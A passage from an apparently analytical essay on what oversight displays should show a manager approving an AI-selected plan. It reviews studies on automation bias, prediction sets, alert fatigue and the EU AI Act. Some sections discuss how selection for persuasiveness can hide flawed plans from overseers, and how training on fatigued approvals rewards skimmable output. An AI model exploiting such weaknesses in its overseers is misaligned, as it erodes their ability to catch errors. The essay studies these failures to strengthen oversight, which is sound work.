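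The version of the tool influenced how the pilots explored alternatives and what they decided. In 1997 the same researchers published an analysis that added 27 airline dispatchers. They concluded that people who saw a recommendation early in their own analysis could assess the situation and evaluate other solutions differently as a result. The pilots with the most automated version could still sketch other routes, so access to alternatives did not fully protect them from the influence of the first suggestion. A button marked "other plans" might do little to help the hospital's manager if she presses it after reading the winning plan.

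*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people in a simulated flight task missed events that a usually reliable aid had failed to signal. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when fully reliable instruments showed the correct information.

Explanations can make the problem worse. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutoring decisions and found that people who saw a wrong AI suggestion made more errors than people who saw none. Adding the AI's written reasoning increased those errors, while highlighting passages in the text had no clear effect. Crowd workers were misled more often than tutors in several conditions, so knowing the subject seems to help. The manager knows her hospital well, but that may not help her spot the flaw in her plan, which concerns data formats.

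### What only a comparison reveals

Some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a secondhand music dictionary. Some saw only one of two dictionaries, and others saw both.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Price when people saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Price when people saw both | $19 | $27 |

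Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who saw only one dictionary therefore gave the cover more weight. Seeing both let people judge the number of entries, which most buyers would probably agree matters more than the cover.

A migration plan also has some qualities that are easy to judge alone and others that are hard to judge without a comparison. The manager can tell from one plan whether it is clear and well organized. She may not know whether six hours without patient records is a long time for a migration until she sees a plan that keeps each department offline for only 40 minutes. If she sees only one plan, she may give too much weight to its presentation, which a selector trained on people's approval is likely to have improved.

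Comparison also seems to make people more willing to criticize. In 2006 Maryam Tohidi and colleagues asked people to test either one interface design or three that did the same job in different styles. People who saw a single design rated it higher and were more reluctant to criticize it than people who saw the same design among three. But seeing three designs did not lead people to suggest many useful improvements. If shown alternatives, the manager might likewise become less satisfied with the overnight plan without discovering what is wrong with it.

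A comparison reveals only the differences between the plans shown. If both plans assume that the record formats match, comparing them won't draw the overseer's attention to that assumption. Comparison can also exaggerate small differences. Hsee and Jiao Zhang called this *distinction bias* in 2004, arguing that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much some differences will matter once they live with only one of them.

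The choice of alternatives can even favor the winner. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that people choosing between two options can become more likely to pick one of them when a third is added that is clearly worse than that one but not worse than the other. Later researchers had trouble reproducing this *decoy effect* when people judged pictures or verbal descriptions instead of numbers, so it may be weak for written plans. Still, showing the winning overnight plan beside a poor overnight plan and a department-by-department plan could make the winner look better than it is. A system that shows its three highest-scoring drafts could produce that combination by accident.

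### Two answers from an uncertain model

Xu and colleagues tested showing people two alternatives on questions where the AI was least confident. GPT-5-mini wrote its two most likely answers to each question and briefly explained both. On the 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the two answers, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

| Model's own answer | People without help | People who saw two answers |
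|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The 17.4-point gain where the model was right is statistically significant, but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong could be chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which Xu and colleagues interpret as overreliance.

That interpretation needs some care, because people did no worse on average with the two wrong or doubtful answers than without them. The display mostly failed to help where help was most needed. But in 15 cases where neither suggestion was right, the suggestions led people to wrong answers on questions that most unaided people had answered correctly. In 18 other cases, most people found the right answer even though neither suggestion contained it.

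The researchers also read the questions that people got wrong despite being shown the right answer. On some of the hardest logic and science questions, the right answer was often the model's second suggestion, and people seemed to have focused on the first. Randomizing the order of the two answers would test this directly. If the pattern is real, a manager who sees the winning plan first and the plan to delay second may not give the second plan a fair reading.

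People in this experiment saw either two answers or none, so the experiment can't show whether two answers are better than one, which a developer choosing a display would want to know.

### Evidence without a verdict

An overseer may benefit more from the material behind a recommendation than from a second recommendation. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output, then looked at the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

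People who saw the search results and selected quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, were right about 79.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. On sentences the AI had misjudged, people were right about 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it. That difference could be chance, but the evidence did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong.

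Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly but made people significantly worse than unaided reviewers on those it had misjudged, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Another group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Unlike the debates about hidden stories, this neither helped nor harmed them, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored both outputs.

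The advantage of showing evidence alone is somewhat fragile. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, and only this one improved overall accuracy, with a p-value of 0.023. Nine independent tests of useless aids would produce at least one effect this clear, in either direction, about 19% of the time. The advantage also disappeared in a later round, when the reviewers had more practice and were much more accurate without help. In that round, showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate.

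In the hospital case, the relevant lines from both format specifications would serve the same purpose as the quotations, with no recommendation to proceed or delay. But a system can only select evidence on a question it has identified. None of the overnight drafts addressed whether the formats matched, so a search for evidence on their claims might have found nothing about it.

### Lists that grow with uncertainty

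A display could also show one answer when the AI is fairly sure and several when it isn't. A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers that does this. *Conformal prediction*, the usual way to make one, has three steps:

1. The developer runs the model on examples with known answers and records the score it gives each right answer.
2. The developer finds a cut-off that most of those right answers pass, say 95%.
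3. For each new case, the system lists every answer whose score passes the cut-off.

If the new cases resemble the examples, the list contains the right answer about 95% of the time on average, though the rate may be lower for some kinds of case. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that this guarantee leaves open how a person should use the list.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs, labeling emotions in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the three answers a model rated most likely, and some saw a prediction set, a list that is shorter when the model is more certain. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers and were about as likely as the lists of three to contain the right answer. People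 did better with the sets on all three tasks. The advantage was largest when the model was sure enough to list a single answer, so much of the benefit came from leaving options out.

Even with this help, people did worse than the model alone on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, for instance, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the model. Cresswell and colleagues did not include a group that always saw one answer.

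The closest test of one option against several is *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). In it, 599 people labeled photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They saw the model's most likely label, its ten most likely labels, a prediction set, or no predictions. They could also search the full list of labels themselves. The researchers deliberately included many difficult images, some of which they had blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost.

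| Images | No predictions | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard and altered, sets of about 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard and altered, sets of about 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Overall, it made little difference whether people saw one label or many. On easy altered images, people were most accurate with one label, at 89.6% against 79.5% with prediction sets. The model's first choice was always right on those images, so extra labels could only distract people.

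The two groups of hard images show when a list helps. In the group with shorter sets, the model's first choice was always wrong, but its top ten included the right label 60% of the time. People did much better with ten labels than with one. In the group with longer sets, the top ten included the right label only 20% of the time, and people did worse with ten labels than with one. In both groups, people shown predictions did worse than people shown none.

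Differences in how people searched probably explain part of this. About 60% of those who saw one label searched the full catalogue of labels for a better match, compared with 23% and 28% of those who saw more. People can be prompted to look elsewhere when the only label they see is obviously wrong, but can assume that a list of ten must contain the answer. A manager choosing among three plans may feel that she has considered the alternatives, even if none of them accounts for the record formats.

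Some researchers have gone further and required people to choose from the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) found that this produced better results than letting people choose an answer outside it. But the rule also makes some people wrong who would have been right on their own. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to limit how often that happens and found that doing so lowers average accuracy somewhat. An overseer needs to be able to reject everything on the list, since one of her main jobs is to stop a plan from going ahead when all the available plans are bad.

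Conformal prediction is also hard to apply to the hospital. It needs examples with known right answers and a set of possible answers that the system can score. Nobody has a collection of past migrations labeled with the plan that would have worked best.

### Second opinions

The manager could get a second adviser's view of the winning plan instead of several options from one model. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of the 20 reviews. Some also saw the verdict of another person, chosen to agree with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

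People who saw a second opinion followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but also when it was right. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, and they took longer. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, a small increase in how often people rejected correct advice could cancel a much larger decrease in how often they accepted wrong advice. Another experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether the second opinion was attributed to a person or another AI.

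Some of the second opinions were poor. With only two possible answers, an adviser who agreed with this AI on 30% of the reviews could be right about at most 55% of them. A better adviser might have improved people's accuracy, but the experiment does show that people did not reliably tell useful disagreement from useless, much like the people who read contradictory passages about Nobel laureates.

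An overseer can get better outcomes without becoming more accurate, because her two kinds of mistake have different costs. Suppose a second opinion leads hospitals to refuse three more flawed plans and three more sound ones, which leaves their accuracy unchanged. At the earlier costs of $200,000 for a failed migration and $100,000 for a needless delay, they save $600,000 and lose $300,000.

Lu and colleagues also let people choose whether to ask for a second opinion, which removed the extra time. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. The researchers compared them with similar people in the control group, but the groups may still have differed in other ways because people chose whether to ask. Asking also requires some suspicion that the first answer is wrong, and a manager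 has little reason to suspect a persuasive plan with a hidden flaw.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) varied the number of AI advisers. In its first study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, criminal reoffending or interest in a second date. They guessed first, then saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time, before giving a final answer. Final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one for incomes (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not significantly more accurate for reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any of the three tasks.

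People who had started with the right answer were much more likely to keep it when one of the three AIs agreed with them. They kept it 60% to 75% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 21% to 42% when all three AIs disagreed with them. But a dissenting AI also made people who had started with the wrong answer less likely to switch to a correct majority. They switched 54% to 90% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 31% to 46% of the time when one dissented.

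With five AIs, advice improved people's answers when the AIs split four to one, but not when they split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba think near-even splits confused people. People did improve after seeing two-to-one splits. If the AIs' errors were independent, the majority would be right 70% of the time in both two-to-one and three-to-two splits, so the difference may be that five conflicting explanations are harder to use than three. But the AIs had learned from the same data, so their errors were probably correlated, and the two kinds of split may not have been equally informative.

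### The cost of more options

Extra options slowed people down in some of these experiments but not all. Second opinions did when the researchers always displayed them. The prediction sets of Cresswell and colleagues had no consistent effect on time, perhaps because a short list narrows the search but also adds reading. The options in these experiments were mostly single words or verdicts. Three migration plans could easily take the manager three times as long to read as one, and if her time is fixed, she will read each less carefully.

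The order of the options matters too. In 2007 Bing Pan and colleagues showed students Google search results, sometimes in reverse order without telling them. The students still favored results near the top, even when those were less relevant. If the manager's screen ranks plans by score, the scores will probably influence her choice as well as determine which plans she sees. Showing the plans in random order would reduce that influence, but it would also hide useful information if the scoring model is good.

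*Choice overload* is the idea that too many options can make people choose worse, regret their choice or avoid choosing. In the best-known study, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported in 2000 that 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought a jar, compared with 3% at a display of 24. But in 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments, with about 5,000 participants in total, and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments.

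In 2015 Alexander Chernev and colleagues analyzed 99 results to find out when overload occurs. It was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult or people were unsure what they wanted. A choice among sixteen long plans meets the first two conditions, and perhaps the third. But most of this research is about shoppers and measures satisfaction or willingness to choose, so it is weak evidence of whether someone would notice a flaw.

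Even two options can discourage a decision. In a 1995 study by Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir, family doctors who read about a patient with arthritis were less likely to prescribe any drug when they had two to choose between than when they had one. The manager might similarly postpone the migration because she can't decide between two good plans. Such a delay has drawbacks, and it doesn't fix a flaw that both plans share.

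### When one recommendation is enough

The best argument for a single recommendation is that people can use it well if they can check it quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for courts that review debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court average about four minutes per case. Of 188 sampled cases that the court had decided for the debt collector, 4% had defects that should have prevented the ruling.

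The assistant recommends whether a case meets each legal requirement and links every recommendation to highlighted passages in the documents. In a controlled study by Worledge and colleagues with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those who worked alone, and 25.9% faster. A list of alternative verdicts would add little, because each requirement is either met or not and the reviewer can check the cited passage. The study compared the assistant with no help, so it shows that one recommendation can improve both speed and accuracy, but not that one is better than several.

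More detail about one recommendation doesn't always make people better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave advice based on several kinds of input and was right 75% of the time. Showing its separate verdict on each kind of input, along with explanations, raised the share of good decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. Nearly all of the pattern was what would be expected if people had simply agreed with the AI more often. Agreeing more often helps on average when the AI is better than the person, and in this study overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. But it won't help the manager recognize the occasional plan she should refuse.

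Asking the reviewer specific questions may work better. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task along with the draft it produced. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, and others considered what would happen if a key step changed. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to the mental effort people reported. People thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a developer who relies on users' preferences could pick the less effective kind. Combining both kinds brought no clear benefit.

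This option is appealing for the hospital because all the overnight plans assume that both systems store records in the same format. The manager might not notice that assumption on her own. She would learn of it by seeing the lone draft, while a general prompt to look for assumptions would leave her to find it herself.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments compared people who saw only the winner from a large pool of candidates with people who also saw some of the losers. Xu and colleagues compared showing people two answers with showing them none. The image-labeling experiment compared showing one label with showing several, but none had been selected from a large batch as the most convincing. The debates about stories used arguments selected as the best of sixteen, but the researchers had arranged for one side to be right.

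Strong selection could change the results in either direction. In the earlier example of 100 plans, six sound plans and three with hidden flaws shared the top score. If the system shows two of those nine at random, there is a 50% chance that one is sound and the other flawed. If it shows three, the chance of including both kinds is 75%. The manager could then notice that one plan assigns two clerks to check mismatched entries and another doesn't mention them.

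She might ask why the clerks are missing from the second plan, which would expose the flaw. Or she might conclude that the second plan is simpler and cheaper, and choose it. Hsee's experiment gives some reason to expect that comparing the plans would make the difference easier to notice, but not that she would interpret it correctly.

An experiment could test this with plans whose flaws the researchers already know. Some reviewers would see only the winner, some would also see rejected plans, and others would see the winner with as much extra detail about it as the rejected plans would add, to separate the effect of seeing alternatives from the effect of reading more. The researchers would repeat the comparison with winners chosen from one, sixteen and a thousand candidates, giving every reviewer the same amount of time. They would need to separately count the flawed plans approved and the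 sound plans refused, because if they counted only approvals of flawed plans, a display that merely made reviewers more suspicious could look like an improvement.

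## What an oversight display could show, and at what cost

For now, developers must decide what to show overseers without that experiment's results. The table compares four displays they could build for the hospital. Each includes everything in the one above it, and the times assume the manager takes 15 minutes to read a plan carefully.

| Display | Manager's time | What she regains | Mistake it invites |
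|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The winning plan alone | 15 minutes | Nothing | Taking the plan for the AI's only idea |
| 2. Adds a record of how the system chose the plan, and a fresh test of it | 17 minutes | A less inflated estimate of its quality | Treating a clean test as proof |
| 3. Adds the groups of drafts and the strongest minority proposal | 20 minutes, or 35 if she reads the second plan in full | Knowledge of the other strategies | Counting drafts as votes |
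| 4. Adds an independent critic's best objection and a reply | 25 to 40 minutes, plus an hour of a technician's time to check the objection | A stated reason to doubt the plan | Thinking that a reply settles the objection |

With the first display, she gives all her attention to the plan the hospital may carry out. But one polished answer can make people trust a system too much and overlook its errors, a concern that *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) draws from earlier research.

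The second display might show the manager that a scoring model picked the plan from 16 drafts, giving it 78 against an average of 60. It might also show that the hospital then used the plan to copy 1,000 sample records and could open all of them. The trial result is the most valuable item because it wasn't used to choose the plan. But if the new system misreads one record in 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of missing all the bad ones. At that rate, a hospital with 400,000 records would find about 200 unreadable the next morning. Picking sample records to cover every format in use would probably catch more such problems than doubling the size of a random sample.

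The third display needs a way to show how the drafts divide. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that merges many outputs into one diagram, with a shared path that branches wherever the wording differs. They tested it in three online experiments with 40 to 47 people each. The diagram made people better at judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied, but they were better at finding specific differences with a plain list, and they said they wanted both. The diagram suits short texts with similar structures, so it wouldn't work for migration plans, but the hospital could combine an overview with the full drafts, one click away. The overview should be in words, since screen readers can't convey color codes and interactive graphics.

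The display could also organize the drafts by the decisions behind them, as the interface in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) does. One decision for the hospital is whether to move everything at once. Another is how to handle records whose formats don't match, and the manager could see at a glance that fifteen of the drafts don't address it.

On the fourth display, the critic might object that the plan never confirms that both systems read each field the same way, and the reply might be that all 1,000 sample records opened. The sample could easily have missed the bad records, but the reply sounds like an answer, and the manager reads it last. Elasky and colleagues found that further argument after the first critique added almost nothing, so a developer could leave out any reply that gives the manager nothing to check.

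### When the manager does the picking

To avoid all this, a developer could give the manager all sixteen plans and let her choose, but people also favor plans that look good. In the earlier example of 100 plans, those with hidden flaws were three times as likely as the sound ones to reach the top score. If the manager's taste matches the scoring model's, she rejects every plan with a visible flaw and picks the most appealing of the rest.

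If she reads random drafts until one passes, that draft has a hidden flaw 14% of the time. The rate rises to about 17% if she picks from three drafts and about 28% if she picks from sixteen. The scoring model's choice was flawed 33% of the time, so spending a whole afternoon reading drafts would hardly have helped her.

Her choice would improve the result if her judgement differed from the scoring model's in useful ways. She knows how many nurses work at night and which wards can manage on paper, so a plan that she approves and the model scores highly has passed two somewhat different checks. Her choice is therefore most useful if she writes down what the wards need before she reads any plan, and then compares the plans on those points. The trial migration should come after she has chosen, since a trial of the model's top-scoring plan is little evidence about a different one, and she may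 have chosen hers partly because she overrated it.

### Whoever writes the summary selects again

Few managers will read sixteen plans, so the third display depends on a summary, probably one written by a language model. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which 18 language models summarized 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States on ten public questions. The summaries tended to underrepresent minority views.

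Asking another model to check the summary may not help much. When general-purpose models rated summaries for qualities such as how well they represented a given opinion, the correlation between their ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4. A small model the researchers trained for this job reached about 0.48, which still leaves plenty of room for error.

The hospital's display has room for only one of the two minority proposals. If the system shows the more common one, the manager reads about moving one department at a time and again doesn't learn about the mismatched formats. A better rule is to show the proposal that raises a problem that, if real, would make the winning plan fail. Under that rule, the manager sees the single draft that mentions the formats, whatever its score.

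A model would still have to apply the rule, and it could miss the point of the draft or water it down. The developer can limit the damage by quoting the objection verbatim and listing every other objection in one line each. Software can check that each of the sixteen drafts appears in exactly one group. The summary should also include what the objecting agent had read, so that the objection doesn't lose its source, as the dissent did in the CIA's public summary on Iraq.

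### Alternatives that flatter the favorite

In his memoir *White House Years*, Henry Kissinger joked that officials who want to keep the present policy will offer it alongside nuclear war and surrender. A display can steer an overseer toward one proposal more subtly through the decoy effect, in which people find an option more attractive when a similar but clearly worse one is shown with it.

Suppose the winning overnight plan would cost $40,000 and leave the wards without records for six hours. The best department-by-department plan would cost $70,000 and take each department offline for 40 minutes. Neither is better on both counts, so the manager has to decide how much the extra hours matter. Now the system adds a second overnight plan that costs $45,000 and takes eight hours. It is worse than the winner on both counts, but worse than the departmental plan only on downtime. That gives her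 an easy argument for the winner, even though the two serious plans haven't changed. Showing the numbers in a neat table might make the effect stronger.

The winner also has a less obvious advantage because it is the best of eleven overnight drafts. If scores within each strategy are normally distributed, the best of eleven is on average 1.6 standard deviations above its strategy's mean. The best of the four departmental drafts is about 1.0 above its own mean. The only draft that recommends a delay has no such advantage, so the manager would be comparing the best of several attempts at one strategy with an ordinary attempt at another.

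The developer can fix this without taking any of the overseer's time by having the system write ten more plans that recommend a delay and show the best one. This also selects the delay plan for persuasiveness, so it makes the comparison fairer but neither plan more truthful. The developer should also set the rule for choosing alternatives before the system writes any drafts. For example, the display could show the best draft of each strategy, at the same length and in the same layout, and leave out any plan that is worse than another on every measure in the table.

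### Warnings that people stop reading

If every plan comes with an objection, people may stop reading the objections. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind of fatigue. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask permission before running many commands, and users approved 97% of the requests. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

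Anthropic published these figures to support making the automatic check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the hospital's manager. But the same source also reports, more hopefully for her, that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent asked them to approve. They may have rejected many as a matter of taste, but they evidently weren't approving plans by reflex.

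Hospitals have had this problem with software alerts for years. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied about 1.3 million reminders to 112 clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled made no clear difference, and new reminders did not lose their effect over the following months.

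These are comparisons between clinicians, not an experiment, and accepting a reminder isn't always correct, but they suggest that crowding and repetition do more harm than familiarity. The hospital could therefore show only one objection and remove it once a technician has dealt with it.

The manager should also see the objection when she is about to approve the plan, not when she logs in. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. Another review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, lists further remedies, such as ranking alerts by severity and requiring a written reason for overriding the most serious ones. Individual hospitals have shown that these remedies are feasible, but not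 that they prevent harm.

### When to show more

Overseers have limited attention, so the fuller displays should be kept for decisions that justify them. Suppose the fourth display costs the hospital $150 in staff time. If a failed migration costs $200,000, the display pays for itself by preventing one failure in about 1,300 uses. If the hospital can switch back because it keeps its old system running for a week, and a failure therefore costs only $10,000, the display has to prevent one failure in about 67 uses. Whether the hospital can undo a mistake may therefore matter more than the size of the project.

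This leaves out the cost of false alarms. If each needless delay cost $100,000, a display that delayed more than two sound migrations for every $200,000 failure it prevented would lose money, however little time it took to read.

Disagreement among the candidates is another possible trigger. Jain and colleagues had their AI fact-checker judge each sentence up to 50 times and take the majority verdict. For the 280 of 1,918 sentences where no more than 62% of the verdicts agreed, they used people's majority verdict instead. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so the rule raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Giving people the search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. The researchers picked a threshold that did best on these same sentences, so a winner's curse may slightly inflate the gain.

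The hospital's drafts would not have triggered this rule, because 11 of 16 is 69%. Even if all sixteen drafts had recommended an overnight copy, they could still have shared the mistake about formats. Wide disagreement is a good reason to show the manager more, but when the stakes are high and the checks are weak, agreement does little to justify showing her less. Weak checks include a scoring model that nobody has tested on migrations and a trial that covers only some of the record formats.

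Somebody also has to decide when these conditions apply. If a model classified each plan, it could easily label one routine because it had missed the flaw. The hospital would do better to define the categories in advance. For example, it could require the fourth display for any plan that changes patient records in a way staff couldn't reverse within a day.

### When the winner is enough

The overseer needs to see only the winning proposal when a sound checker has confirmed everything the overseer cares about, as Lean can for a mathematical proof. Parts of the hospital's job are similar. If software compares every converted record with the original and finds no difference in meaning, the overseer doesn't need to know how many conversion programs the AI discarded. Defining "no difference in meaning" is the hard part, and it would require someone to compare the formats.

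Showing only the winner also makes sense when the AI is more reliable than the overseer. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that on the sentences where the AI's verdicts mostly agreed, it was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%. Inviting people to reconsider those verdicts could easily have made the results worse.

A related argument against showing the alternatives is that the manager can't tell which of two conversion programs handles dates correctly, so she might choose the wrong one if she saw both. But then she probably can't judge the winning program either, and her approval of it adds very little. It is better to send that question to a technician and leave her the decisions she understands, such as whether the wards can work without records for six hours.

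The system can keep the other fifteen drafts even when the screen shows only the winner. Storing them costs almost nothing, and if the migration fails, investigators could check them for a prediction of the problem.

### Looking after the overseer

A good display won't help much if the overseer is exhausted or no longer knows the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026), argues that overseeing AI agents wears away the skills that overseers need. It also describes a possible feedback loop in which a tired overseer quickly approves fluent plans, the developer counts the approvals as successes and trains on them, and the system learns to write plans that are easy to skim. This loop would again select for persuasiveness, while the overseer became a worse judge of the plans over time.

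Their proposals cover both the software and the workplace, and several would suit the hospital. The manager would record her own view before seeing the AI's plan, so the plan would be less likely to shape it. She could also choose when, or whether, to look at the plan. The agent would stop for explicit verification before any consequential step, and might then offer alternatives instead of a single recommendation, much like the third display. She would review related actions as one batch instead of approving fifty commands one by one.

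Employers would schedule breaks, rotate tasks and have overseers regularly do the work without AI. They would also avoid assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. By that standard, the manager in charge of the migration is a poor choice, since she presumably has a deadline to meet.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. This could work well for someone who approves hundreds of code changes a month, but a manager who approves one migration in ten years would provide almost no data. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring people this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that overseers may start aiming to score well on the measure.

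The proposals come from research on automation and human judgement, but nobody has tested them together, and there is little evidence for some of them. One is to ask overseers what assumption their approval depends on. In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues (a different Ghosh), asking people about a plan's assumptions did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with asking no questions. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who answered these questions as for people who answered none. The unadjusted averages showed the opposite, so the experiment gives a developer little reason to add the questions or to avoid them.

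Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. They doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long series of actions. They agree that better tools would help, but say that no interface can cure exhaustion. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on the approval of exhausted overseers would reward the AI for suiting people in that state.

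Their central claim may be too strong for some kinds of oversight. Among the fact-checkers Jain and colleagues studied, accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. Those people did the checking themselves, which may be what maintains the skill.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires design for human oversight only in *high-risk* systems, a legal category that depends on what a system is for. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically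 or too much.

These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas the Act lists, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

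The hospital's planning tool may not fall under Article 14. According to the amending regulation, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Tools that only assist users or make a service more efficient don't qualify. Software that drafts migration plans seems to be such a tool, even though a bad plan could leave doctors without their patients' records.

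Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that overreliance is the only psychological bias the Act names. The company that provides the system must make overseers aware of this bias, although some of its causes are working conditions that only the customer controls. They also expect this duty to be hard to enforce, because it is difficult to prove that someone relied too much on an AI when nobody knows what the right decision was. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the latest research on overreliance.

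Article 14 doesn't mention rejected candidates. A lawyer might argue that overseers can't interpret a winning argument correctly without knowing how many the system tried, which would support something like the second display. The duty about awareness is less useful here because it concerns the overseer's own habits. If a provider warned the manager every morning that people trust AI too readily, she might read the overnight plan twice, but she still wouldn't know that one of the other drafts described a problem with the record formats.
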